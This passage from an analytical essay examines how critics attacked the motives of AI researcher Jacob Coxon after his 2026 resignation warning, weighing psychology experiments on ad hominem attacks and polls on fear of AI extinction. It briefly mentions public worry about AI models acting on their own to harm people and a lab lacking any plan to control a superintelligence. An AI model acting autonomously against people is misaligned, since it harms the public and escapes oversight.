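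He thought some tabloid articles looked as if they might have been planted, and on that basis suspected that they had been. That reasoning isn't much better than Goertzel's remark that Coxon's timing "proooobbbbbably wasn't a tremendous coincidence". One of the nine lines of attack, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, is an ordinary policy opinion, and counting it as part of a smear campaign makes the campaign look bigger than it was.

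Parts of his case are better supported. Basu reports that Sacks had endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million, meant to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. Sacks, Andreessen and David Friedberg, another All-In host, all sat on the president's science council. The memo also shows that at least one person in Trump's political circle was writing lines of attack for use inside the White House, but it came too late to have started the backlash, which was already two weeks old.

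Johnston acknowledged evidence that didn't fit his account. He said many well-funded groups were pushing the opposite message, and he listed prolific critics with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few commentators on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype.

Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He and Thayer are both right that people with rich backers promote views their backers like, but neither has shown that somebody secretly directed what those people said. Johnston has found no instructions or payments to the people posting, and Thayer found none to Coxon apart from a scholarship four years earlier, if that counts. The closest to direct evidence on either side comes from Pirate Wires' sources, who described a firm booking interviews.

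### Why these claims travelled

Critics could target one named person, Coxon, whose short career anyone could research online in an afternoon. In July, some 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. Researching that many people would have been impractical, which may be why Wang wrote about the letter's organisers and not its signatories. Goertzel says he took the story about Coxon more or less at face value until his son started looking into it.

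The search turned up a funding link. "$20,159 from Good Ventures" sounds as if someone has checked it, and in principle someone could. The sum is small enough to be believable, and its exactness makes it easy to repeat. Goertzel admitted that the figure was gossip, but his admission is much less memorable.

Critics could also draw on existing labels. Sacks had been talking about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" since the previous November, and Bankman-Fried had already made effective altruism notorious. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members placed themselves on the left, 75% were white and nearly 69% were men, with an average age of 32. That makes the movement easy to caricature as a clever young elite. Once critics had labelled Coxon an effective altruist, they could bring up shrimp welfare, fraud and open borders without showing that he had an opinion on any of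 them.

Coxon resigned eight weeks before the 3 November midterms. Dozens of members of Congress responded by calling for action, and Ough notes that most of them were Democrats. Republicans who opposed regulation had to answer a warning that many voters had just seen, and calling it a Democratic operation was quicker than arguing about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. The description was not very accurate, since Republicans had also been sponsoring AI safety bills.

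David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October allows a rough comparison. He too said that his company was not careful enough, and critics could still have used the label and the election against him, yet there is no well-known attack on his motives. His warning reached far fewer people than Coxon's, and nobody had published a grant with his name on it. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that an election and a label have little effect unless critics can attach them to someone famous.

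## What have experiments found about attacks on a speaker's motives?

The people who called Coxon a "doomer", or his resignation "orchestrated", presumably hoped the public would take his warning less seriously. Psychologists have studied this kind of attack for decades, mostly with fictional speakers such as a small-town lawyer, a gangster and a scientist who recommends foot powder. In most experiments, people believe a speaker less once they suspect an ulterior motive. But the size of the effect depends heavily on what the critic alleges, and some experiments found no measurable effect.

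### The discounting principle

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the discounting principle, which says that people become less confident in one explanation of an event when they can see another. For example, readers may infer from a critic's praise that a film is good, but they become less sure if they learn that the studio paid for the critic's holiday, because the gift could also explain the praise. Kelley's augmentation principle covers the opposite case. If the critic takes the holiday and still pans the film, readers become more confident that the film is bad, because the critic had a reason to praise it.

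Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, tested the discounting principle on 165 people who had answered newspaper advertisements. The participants read 24 short descriptions of everyday events. In one, Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund. Some participants learned that someone close to her had recently died of cancer, and estimated the probability that this had contributed to the gift. Others also learned that Susan often gives to charity before making the same estimate. Across all the events, learning of a second possible reason changed the average estimate for the first by less than one percentage point.

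A third group learned that one of the two reasons had definitely contributed. They rated the other reason about 12 points lower than people who knew only that both were possible, and ratings were also lower in 44 of 48 comparisons. They had little logical reason to do this, because Susan could have been both generous and bereaved. In a later experiment, the tendency weakened when participants had more reason to think carefully and answered both versions of the question together.

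If people treat warnings as they treated Susan's gift, saying that Coxon resigned as part of a campaign should do more damage than reporting that he once received an effective altruist scholarship. The campaign claim presents his motive as known, while the scholarship, though much easier to prove, only points to a possible one.

### Biased knowledge and biased reporting

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment in 1978 that separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the method. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal, which might ruin it financially, or make gradual changes and risk polluting the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech favouring the environment.

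Some participants learned about the lawyer's past ties, either to industry or to environmental groups. This could lead them to expect a knowledge bias, meaning that he believed what he said but had a distorted picture of the facts. Others learned who was in his audience, either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism. This could lead them to expect a reporting bias, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he thought.

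When the lawyer's past ties matched his speech, participants considered him sincere but still thought his position less valid. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they considered him insincere as well. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he said something they hadn't expected.

Attributing a speaker's claims to ideology alleges a knowledge bias. Goertzel accepted that Coxon meant what he said, and the experiment suggests that audiences can also discount a speaker they consider completely honest. Attributing the claims to career motives alleges a reporting bias. This charge is more insulting, but a speaker can answer it with evidence about money, as Kokotajlo could when he put his OpenAI shares at risk. Attributing the claims to a grievance could allege either bias.

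These results may exaggerate the harm that an attack does, because Eagly, Wood and Chaiken compared a speaker who confirmed people's suspicions with one who defied them. Part of the gap could be extra credit people gave the surprising speaker. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that also included a speaker about whom people had no expectations. The speaker who said what people expected was slightly less credible than this third speaker, but equally persuasive.

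People can also correct for a speaker's bias without discarding the testimony. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran five experiments in which participants estimated the value of used cars from each car's listed value, the opinions of people who had examined it, or both. Some of these people knew more about cars than others, and some were friends of the buyer or the seller. Expertise affected how much weight participants gave to an opinion, while they adjusted for bias by moving the estimate up or down.

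A reader could adjust a forecast of catastrophe in the same way. Someone who suspects that Kokotajlo's beliefs inflate his estimate might reduce his 70% to 40% or 20%, which would still be alarming. But it is hard to know how far to adjust, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to compare the forecast with, whereas used-car buyers eventually learn what cars sell for.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

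In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could become persuasive by arguing against his own interest. Participants read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. According to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly, the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for tougher law enforcement. Aronson later reported that the criminal did about as well as the respected official who made the same case, but persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency.

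Later researchers added a neutral speaker to the comparison. They found that reluctant speakers, who give evidence against their own side, and neutral speakers were both more persuasive than biased ones and did not differ significantly from each other. Speaking against one's interest may therefore only restore the trust that people would give someone with nothing at stake.

Coxon used this kind of argument when he said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. His former colleagues still did. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Anyone who expects companies to play down the dangers of their products will find this surprising from an employee, and therefore credible, while anyone who thinks talk of extinction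 is advertising will expect an employee to say it. Walster and her colleagues could rely on everyone knowing what a criminal wants from the courts, but people don't agree about what an AI company wants the public to believe.

Extreme claims may benefit less from surprise. Wood draws on social judgment theory, which predicts that people move very little toward a position far from their own. The claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is extremely far from the views of someone who has never worried about AI, so they may dismiss Coxon without assuming anything about his motives.

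### Suspicion and known incentives

People usually take what others say as a sign of what they believe, even when they know someone else dictated the words. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller studied it in *Suspicion of Ulterior Motivation and the Correspondence Bias* (1990). Participants took a man's behaviour at face value even when they learned that he had acted on instructions, but not when they had reason to suspect that he was trying to ingratiate himself or get out of an unwanted job.

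Hilton and colleagues (1993), in *Suspicion and Dispositional Inference*, found that suspicious people appear to think more actively and carefully about why someone behaved as they did. A motive attribution might therefore lead some listeners to check a departing researcher's warning instead of dismissing it. That would help a researcher with good evidence and hurt one without it. But these experiments measured what people concluded about a person, not whether they believed a factual claim.

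Research on jailhouse informants is closer to a test of belief. An informant testifies, often in return for a shorter sentence, that the defendant confessed to him in prison. *Do Judicial Instructions Aid in Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Jailhouse Informants?* describes a mock murder trial in which 60% of participants convicted after hearing an informant, compared with 32% of those who heard the same case without one.

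Telling participants that the informant would get leniency or a reward had no detectable effect on their verdicts. They had probably noticed the deal, because 25 of the 28 additional people the researchers questioned remembered it. But the experiment was too small to rule out a slight discount. It had only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found.

In similar research, participants thought an informant offered five years off his sentence was more self-serving than one with no deal, but no less truthful. In a later mock trial, however, offering an incentive seemed to affect verdicts, though its size had no direct influence.

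One possible explanation is that an informant tells a specific story about something he says he heard, and jurors find it hard to imagine that he made it all up. If so, an attack on motive should do less damage to a specific claim, such as Leike's complaint about computing power, than to a general warning that the world is in danger. Charm may also matter. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the example of the actor Dennis Haysbert, who is effective in insurance commercials even though viewers can see that the insurer is paying him. This is apparently because he seems likeable and straightforward.

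### Attacks on scientists

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on a scientist with criticism of the scientist's evidence. They tested 439 American students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

Each participant rated 12 scientific claims, mixed with other items that disguised the experiment's purpose. Six claims stood alone, and a sentence of criticism followed each of the other six. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, participants then read that the study behind the claim had no control group, that the scientist had long been a paid consultant to the manufacturer, or one of four other criticisms.

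Participants were told to judge the claim, not the scientist, and answered on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The table shows the average fall in support compared with the same claim on its own. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, is that fall divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores varied.

| Criticism | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults | Cohen's d, students | Cohen's d, adults |
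|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

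Barnes and colleagues expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than a conflict of interest, but the differences among the first four criticisms were too small to be reliable. The two attacks on competence had no clear effect.

Suppose the adults give a claim an average score of 3.03 when it stands alone, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. An attack alleging a conflict of interest shifts that average by 0.83 to 3.86, slightly on the unfavourable side. Individual scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If they followed a bell curve, about 50 adults in 100 would rate the claim less favourably than 3.03 before the attack and about 72 would after it, an increase of roughly 22. The same calculation for the students gives an increase of about 16 in 100.

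That is a large effect for a single sentence, and it suggests that a career attribution could be damaging. But the experiment did not test attacks based on ideology or grievance, so it doesn't measure how much damage the word "doomer" does. The results for competence suggest that jokes about Sharma's poetry would have done less harm than evidence that someone was paying him. Specialists may react differently from the public. Barnes and colleagues cite a study by Wolters and colleagues in which scientists judged a researcher's credibility much more by the quality of the methods than by who had funded the work.

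An accusation that the scientist had faked the study's data also did no more damage than an ordinary flaw, although it discredits both the scientist and the study. Barnes and colleagues suggest that once people distrust a claim's source, a second reason for distrust has little further effect. If this is right, critics who had already cited Coxon's scholarship gained little by also citing a publicist and a fellowship, at least among people who already distrusted Coxon because of the scholarship.

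### Experiments on whistleblowers

Researchers who compare revenge, reward and conscience as motives have mostly studied which of them makes people blow the whistle. They have done much less research on whether people then believe the whistleblower.

In a German online experiment, 742 people imagined working in a hospital where a doctor was overcharging a health insurer. A colleague found out and either kept quiet or told the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rated the colleague's moral character from 1 to 6.

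| What the colleague did | Average rating of moral character |
|---|---|
| Told the compliance department | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 3.87 |
| Told a newspaper | 2.83 |
| Kept quiet | 2.64 |

The colleague who went to the newspaper fared little better than the one who did nothing. Participants were more likely to think he wanted to harm others and less likely to think he wanted to do the right thing, even though no critic had suggested this. Most of the departing researchers warned the public, so people may suspect their motives before anyone attacks them.

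The hospital scenario is harsher than most real cases in one respect, because the colleague went straight to the press. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before he published his criticism, and an audience that knows this may judge him less harshly. The researchers also measured the motives participants inferred but did not vary them, so the experiment can't show how participants would have reacted to learning that the colleague wanted revenge. The scenario stated that the fraud was real, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe the colleague.

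In another set of experiments, a researcher did vary the reward. Employees wanted to cooperate less with a known whistleblower than with a neutral colleague, and less still when the company had paid the whistleblower for reporting. The researcher measured willingness to cooperate at work, not belief in the report, and people may avoid someone they consider truthful.

### Can a correction or a warning undo the damage?

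Some of the damage from an attack on a speaker's motives may fade over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people the same articles under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. An article about atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. At first the trustworthy sources changed about 23% of opinions on balance, and the untrustworthy ones under 7%. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. People still remembered what they had read but no longer connected it with its source.

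Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect, and for years they had trouble reproducing it. Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues, in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988), found that it appeared reliably when people learned the reason for distrust after the message, not before. Most people saw Coxon's post before they saw any attack on him, so those who dismissed it in September might have become more worried by November. But participants in these experiments heard the attack once, while Coxon's critics repeated theirs for weeks, and a reminder of the source can lead people to discount the message again.

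Correcting a false attack only partly helps. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson had participants read that a fictional politician had taken donations from a convicted felon. Those who then read a correction accepted it, but still liked the politician less than people who had never seen the accusation. Even if DEY.'s emails proved that it had nothing to do with Coxon's resignation, some readers would probably still feel that something was wrong with the resignation.

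Advance warnings work better in some experiments. Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues tested them on more than 2,000 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree about global warming raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when people also saw a misleading petition of dissenting scientists. Warning people beforehand that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and explaining in detail what was wrong with this petition preserved about two thirds.

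The general warning was itself a motive attribution, and the detailed one added facts that people could check. Both warnings worked, but the detailed one worked much better. Coxon tried something similar when he wrote in his original post that it was not a marketing stunt. Mentioning the scholarship first might have worked better, though no one has tested this with a departing researcher.

### When the attacker also has something to gain

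Audiences can discount an attack for the same reasons they discount a warning. Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson studied this with mock jurors in *Can the Jury Disregard That Information?* (1997). Damaging publicity or inadmissible testimony influenced verdicts even when a judge told jurors to ignore it, but it had much less influence when jurors had reason to suspect the motives of whoever had introduced it.

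Learning who funded an attack can make it less effective. In an experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), participants saw an advertisement in which an unfamiliar group attacked a political candidate. Those who also learned about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007), a review by Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner, found that attacks tend to make people think worse of the attacker and that there is no reliable evidence that negative campaigning wins votes.

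Several of the people who attack "doomers" have obvious interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks had recently launched his own political fund to spend on AI. It also reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the insiders who blamed the "doomers'" rhetoric for a firebomb attack on Altman's home. Readers who knew about these interests would probably discount what these people say about "doomers", but they would have no reason to do so if they saw only the word "doomer" in a stranger's post.

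Such attacks are less likely to make people believe the warnings more than they did before. In Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment, learning about the donors weakened the attack, but that doesn't mean the candidate became more popular than if nobody had attacked him. For an attack to backfire, listeners would have to reason that Sacks would not bother to attack Coxon unless there were some truth in what Coxon said. Some people reason this way about powerful critics, but these experiments don't show that it is common.

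### What carries over to warnings about AI?

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they told people different things about a former AI employee's motives and then measured whether those people believed the employee's warning. Recent research on related questions does not settle whether such claims affect belief.

In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared American attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a panel it surveyed from 2023 to 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they believed the scientists' work causes unintended consequences, not because they thought the scientists were unusually biased. That could help someone like Coxon, who left the field because he thought its work was dangerous.

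*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Afterwards, the 89 people who had completed both surveys gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and the researchers did not vary what attendees knew about Yudkowsky's and Soares's interests.

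Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI risk in August, using focus groups and dials that let people record their reactions as they listened. Its researchers had planned to start with familiar worries about AI and then introduce catastrophe, but found that people also needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible. The break-in at Hugging Face provided one. Focus groups are small and have no control group, but the result suggests that a documented event may be more persuasive than a trustworthy speaker for some listeners. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist also made very little difference.

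The older experiments probably overstate the effect on people who already know something about AI. Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose invented or obscure topics and gave no arguments for the claims, so participants had little besides the scientist to judge them by. They also stated each accusation as a fact. Coxon's readers could look at the arguments, the Hugging Face incident and his colleagues' replies, and see who was accusing him.

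Other differences point the opposite way. Participants read one sentence about a stranger, while a regular user of X might have seen Coxon called a "doomer" dozens of times, and people tend to find repeated statements more believable. Politics may matter even more, because people sometimes consider a biased source that agrees with them more credible than an unbiased one. Trump's remark that the fears were a "hoax" could have changed his supporters' opinions a lot and his opponents' very little, or even in the opposite direction. An average over both groups would hide this. The use of students is a smaller concern, at least in the work of Barnes and colleagues, who found the same pattern among older adults.

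The effect of a label is also hard to isolate. *When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022) criticises classic experiments that compared, for example, a Princeton professor with a high school class, because the two differ in many ways besides credibility. Similarly, the word "doomer" may suggest that a person is biased, gloomy or odd, or belongs to a group the reader dislikes. Only the suggestion of bias is a claim about why the person spoke.

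In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show everyone the same resignation post, randomly assigning each person to see it alone or with a bare label, a documented funding link, the same link plus a disclosure of the critic's own investments, or a criticism of the argument. They would then ask how likely the warning is to be true, and ask again a month later. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 45% to 40%.

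## Did the attributions make people believe the departing researchers less?

Without such an experiment, the evidence from autumn 2026 is indirect and consists of opinion polls, politicians' statements, and what other AI researchers said after Coxon resigned. Americans stayed worried about AI during the attacks on him, but the polls can't show whether they would have worried more without the attacks. Politicians mostly kept to positions they already held. Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, the first before the attacks began.

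### Polls taken after Coxon resigned

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. Parker Thayer and the All-In hosts had already said the publicity was organised, and Trump called the fears a hoax on the second day of interviews. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and the share was 70% among Kamala Harris voters and 60% among Trump voters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that both groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

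Other pollsters found widespread worry that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

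Comparing these figures with earlier ones may not show a trend, because the polls asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters at the end of May in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely.

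In date order, the figures fall from 53% to 41% to 27%, then rise to 63% and 73%. Opinion probably changed less than that, because the polls asked different questions. People can more easily call a risk moderate than say extinction is likely, and more easily still say they are somewhat concerned about it. Counting only the top two answers in the Politico poll lowers its figure from 63% to 37%.

Quinnipiac's polls allow a cleaner comparison because they asked one of the same questions in March and September. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac had reported in March that this share was increasing, so opinion had already worsened at least five months before Coxon's post.

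Strict measures also had public support before Coxon's post. On 9 September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Coxon had posted only the evening before, so nearly all respondents must have answered without having heard of him.

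### Did Republicans become less worried?

The best sign that the attacks worked comes from polls about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, carried out on 24–28 September. By then critics had made most of their allegations against Coxon, and the one about a publicity firm appeared on the first day of interviews. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

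Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same result from February, when 63% said "too quickly". But the parties seem to disagree more than they did in the spring, when YouGov (2026) twice asked a similar question.

| Interviews (2026) | Pollster | All adults who said "too fast" or "too quickly" | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
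| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | – | – |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | A majority | 71% | 66% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |

The gap between the parties was nine points in early May, five at the end of the month and about 25 in late September. Nearly all of the change was among Republicans. One would expect this if Republicans had listened to Trump, Sacks and the All-In hosts and concluded that the alarm was a political operation.

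There are other explanations, though. The pollsters used different panels and wording, which can easily shift a result by several points. Trump was also arguing that a slowdown would help China, and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll cared more than Democrats about competing with other countries. A Republican who accepted that argument might stop saying AI is moving too fast while still believing Coxon's warning. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause.

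Some conservatives doubted warnings from the industry before anyone attacked Coxon. In late July, Engagious told its focus groups that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. So part of the difference between the parties in September may have existed before the attributions.

AP-NORC could have settled this only by also asking the same panel the same question in August. If Republicans' answers had dropped sharply between then and late September, the attacks would be a plausible cause, along with Trump's argument about China.

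### Why worry about AI doesn't measure belief in Coxon

People can fear AI without believing those who warn about it. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only about half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it. So at least 13% of respondents saw the risk without saying the leaders were sincere. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

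Several other things happened at about the same time as Coxon's resignation:

- OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July.
- Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, who hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts, came out the same day as Coxon's post, according to Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*.
- On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together, and Altman and Musk endorsed it.
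- Candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres.

All of these could have changed what people told pollsters. The first three would tend to increase worry, so they could have hidden any drop that the attacks on Coxon caused.

### Sincerity and trust in executives

No well-known poll covers whether people thought Coxon or other former employees were sincere. The nearest is Politico's question about AI leaders. About half of respondents thought the leaders meant their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore calls the sceptics a "loud minority", but a quarter of the country is still a lot of people.

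This question doesn't cover the main charges against Coxon. Goertzel never said Coxon was selling anything. A respondent who believed that a movement of "doomers" had planned the resignation could still have answered that AI leaders sincerely believe their warnings.

Far fewer Americans trust AI company leaders than think they mean their warnings. Quinnipiac found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in these leaders and 74% had little or none. Taken with the Politico result, this means that at least about a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings but don't trust them. It is reasonable to hold both views, because someone who believes that Amodei is frightened of AI and keeps building it anyway has a good reason not to trust him.

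Young adults are even more distrustful. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab in which more than three quarters of young Americans did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% did not trust Altman.

Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI and 15% trusted AI companies to. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 54% had at least some trust in independent scientists, while 34% had no trust at all in the chief executives of AI companies.

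A former employee could fall into either group. Quitting may lead the public to see them as an independent expert rather than a company man. If so, the claim that a movement or a publicist is behind them could do real damage by making them seem less independent. But this is a guess, because both surveys were about who should make decisions, and people may be willing to listen to a warning from someone they wouldn't put in charge.

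### Politicians and officials

The officials who questioned the motives behind the warnings were mostly in or near the Trump administration. None of them appears to have changed his mind because of what critics found out about Coxon. Sacks had been attacking "doomers" for almost a year, and Trump's concern about China would have given him a reason to oppose a slowdown even if nobody had paid for Coxon's studies.

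Most of the politicians on the other side had also made up their minds already. The technology blogger paddo points out in an account of the affair, *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on his pause bill before Coxon resigned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, as saying "We need to pump the brakes" until there are rules. He wanted mandatory safeguards and testing, which Congress could require without deciding whether Coxon was sincere.

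Lambert, who researches AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that other politicians took up the issue because it was popular. That motive attribution may well be right too, but like Coxon's scholarship, it has little bearing on whether a pause is wise.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. He had no obvious party reason to say so, since the president was about to call the same fears a hoax. The clearest example of an attribution changing an official's mind would be Cruz later dropping the subject and giving the allegations as his reason, but there is no well-known case of him or anyone else in Congress doing this.

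Someone could check more systematically by comparing what every member of Congress said about Coxon between 8 and 23 September with what the same members said after the report about his publicist. Silence after the report would be hard to interpret, because most members were campaigning by then and had other things to talk about.

In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though some of them were probably thinking of jobs or data centres.

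### Colleagues and other researchers

Evan Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon posted, according to the IDs of the two posts. (The Next Web says he posted the following day, which was true in Europe.) Thayer's thread came some 17 hours later, so Hubinger hadn't heard the attacks when he wrote "Jacob is correct here". His reply therefore isn't evidence that he considered them and was unmoved.

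Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff said the companies should slow down. Anthropic praised its own safeguards in its official statement, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Amodei's response is a more useful test because critics had already been attacking Coxon for four days. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He could easily have dismissed Coxon as a newcomer. He may have had other reasons to be kind, since he had just published his own essay on slowing down and attacking Coxon would have undermined it.

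Critics have fewer ways to discount a departing researcher's warning when someone who stayed at the company agrees with it. Attributing a warning to a grievance implies that the person would not have issued it otherwise. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had no known grievance, but he said much the same thing, so a grievance isn't needed to explain why someone there would say it. The same applies to the suggestion that Coxon was looking for a new career.

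In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a committed employee's warning raised a listener's belief that the lab was careless from 30% to 39%. Suppose a colleague without that commitment then agrees in public, and that such a colleague would do so 30% of the time if the lab were careless and 5% of the time if it were careful. The listener's belief should rise to about 79%. If the colleague was also committed, and would have agreed 20% of the time even at a careful lab, belief should rise only to about 49%.

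Critics of effective altruism will say that the second calculation fits Anthropic better because many of its staff belong to the movement, and they have a point. If colleagues share a departing researcher's ideology, their agreement does little to rebut the claim that ideology motivated him. Their agreement also doesn't rebut the charge of advertising, since employees who stay have more to gain from the company's reputation than someone who left before his stock vested.

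The colleagues also didn't confirm everything Coxon had written. Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, but he believed the company was trying its best. Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, but Amodei disagreed, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". So a listener can be quite sure that senior people at Anthropic fear AI, but less sure that they think their employer is behaving badly.

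Lambert doubts Coxon's forecast but not his sincerity. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He also thinks Coxon coordinated with the Wall Street Journal and probably asked advocacy groups to share his post. Even so, he wrote that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions", and he objected to people making a scapegoat of him. Lambert's disbelief rests on his view of the technology. He expects AI to speed up AI research much less than people at the companies expect, because of human bottlenecks and because models remain weak at things like intuition and creativity.

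He does criticize the people at the companies, saying they are out of touch and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. This is harder to answer than attacks aimed only at Coxon, because it applies equally to the people who stayed. Their agreement with Coxon can't rebut it, so a rebuttal would have to come from people outside the companies.

Some AI researchers have expressed concerns similar to those of the researchers who left. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that they believed Coxon, since they may have held this opinion for years. But two months of talk about "doomers" had evidently not made this opinion disreputable among them.

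### The 2024 exits and David Robinson

Lichtenberg pointed out that Coxon was repeating a warning people had heard before. Earlier resignations got far less attention and also drew milder attacks.

| Departure | Views of the resignation post | Response from the company or colleagues | Main attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
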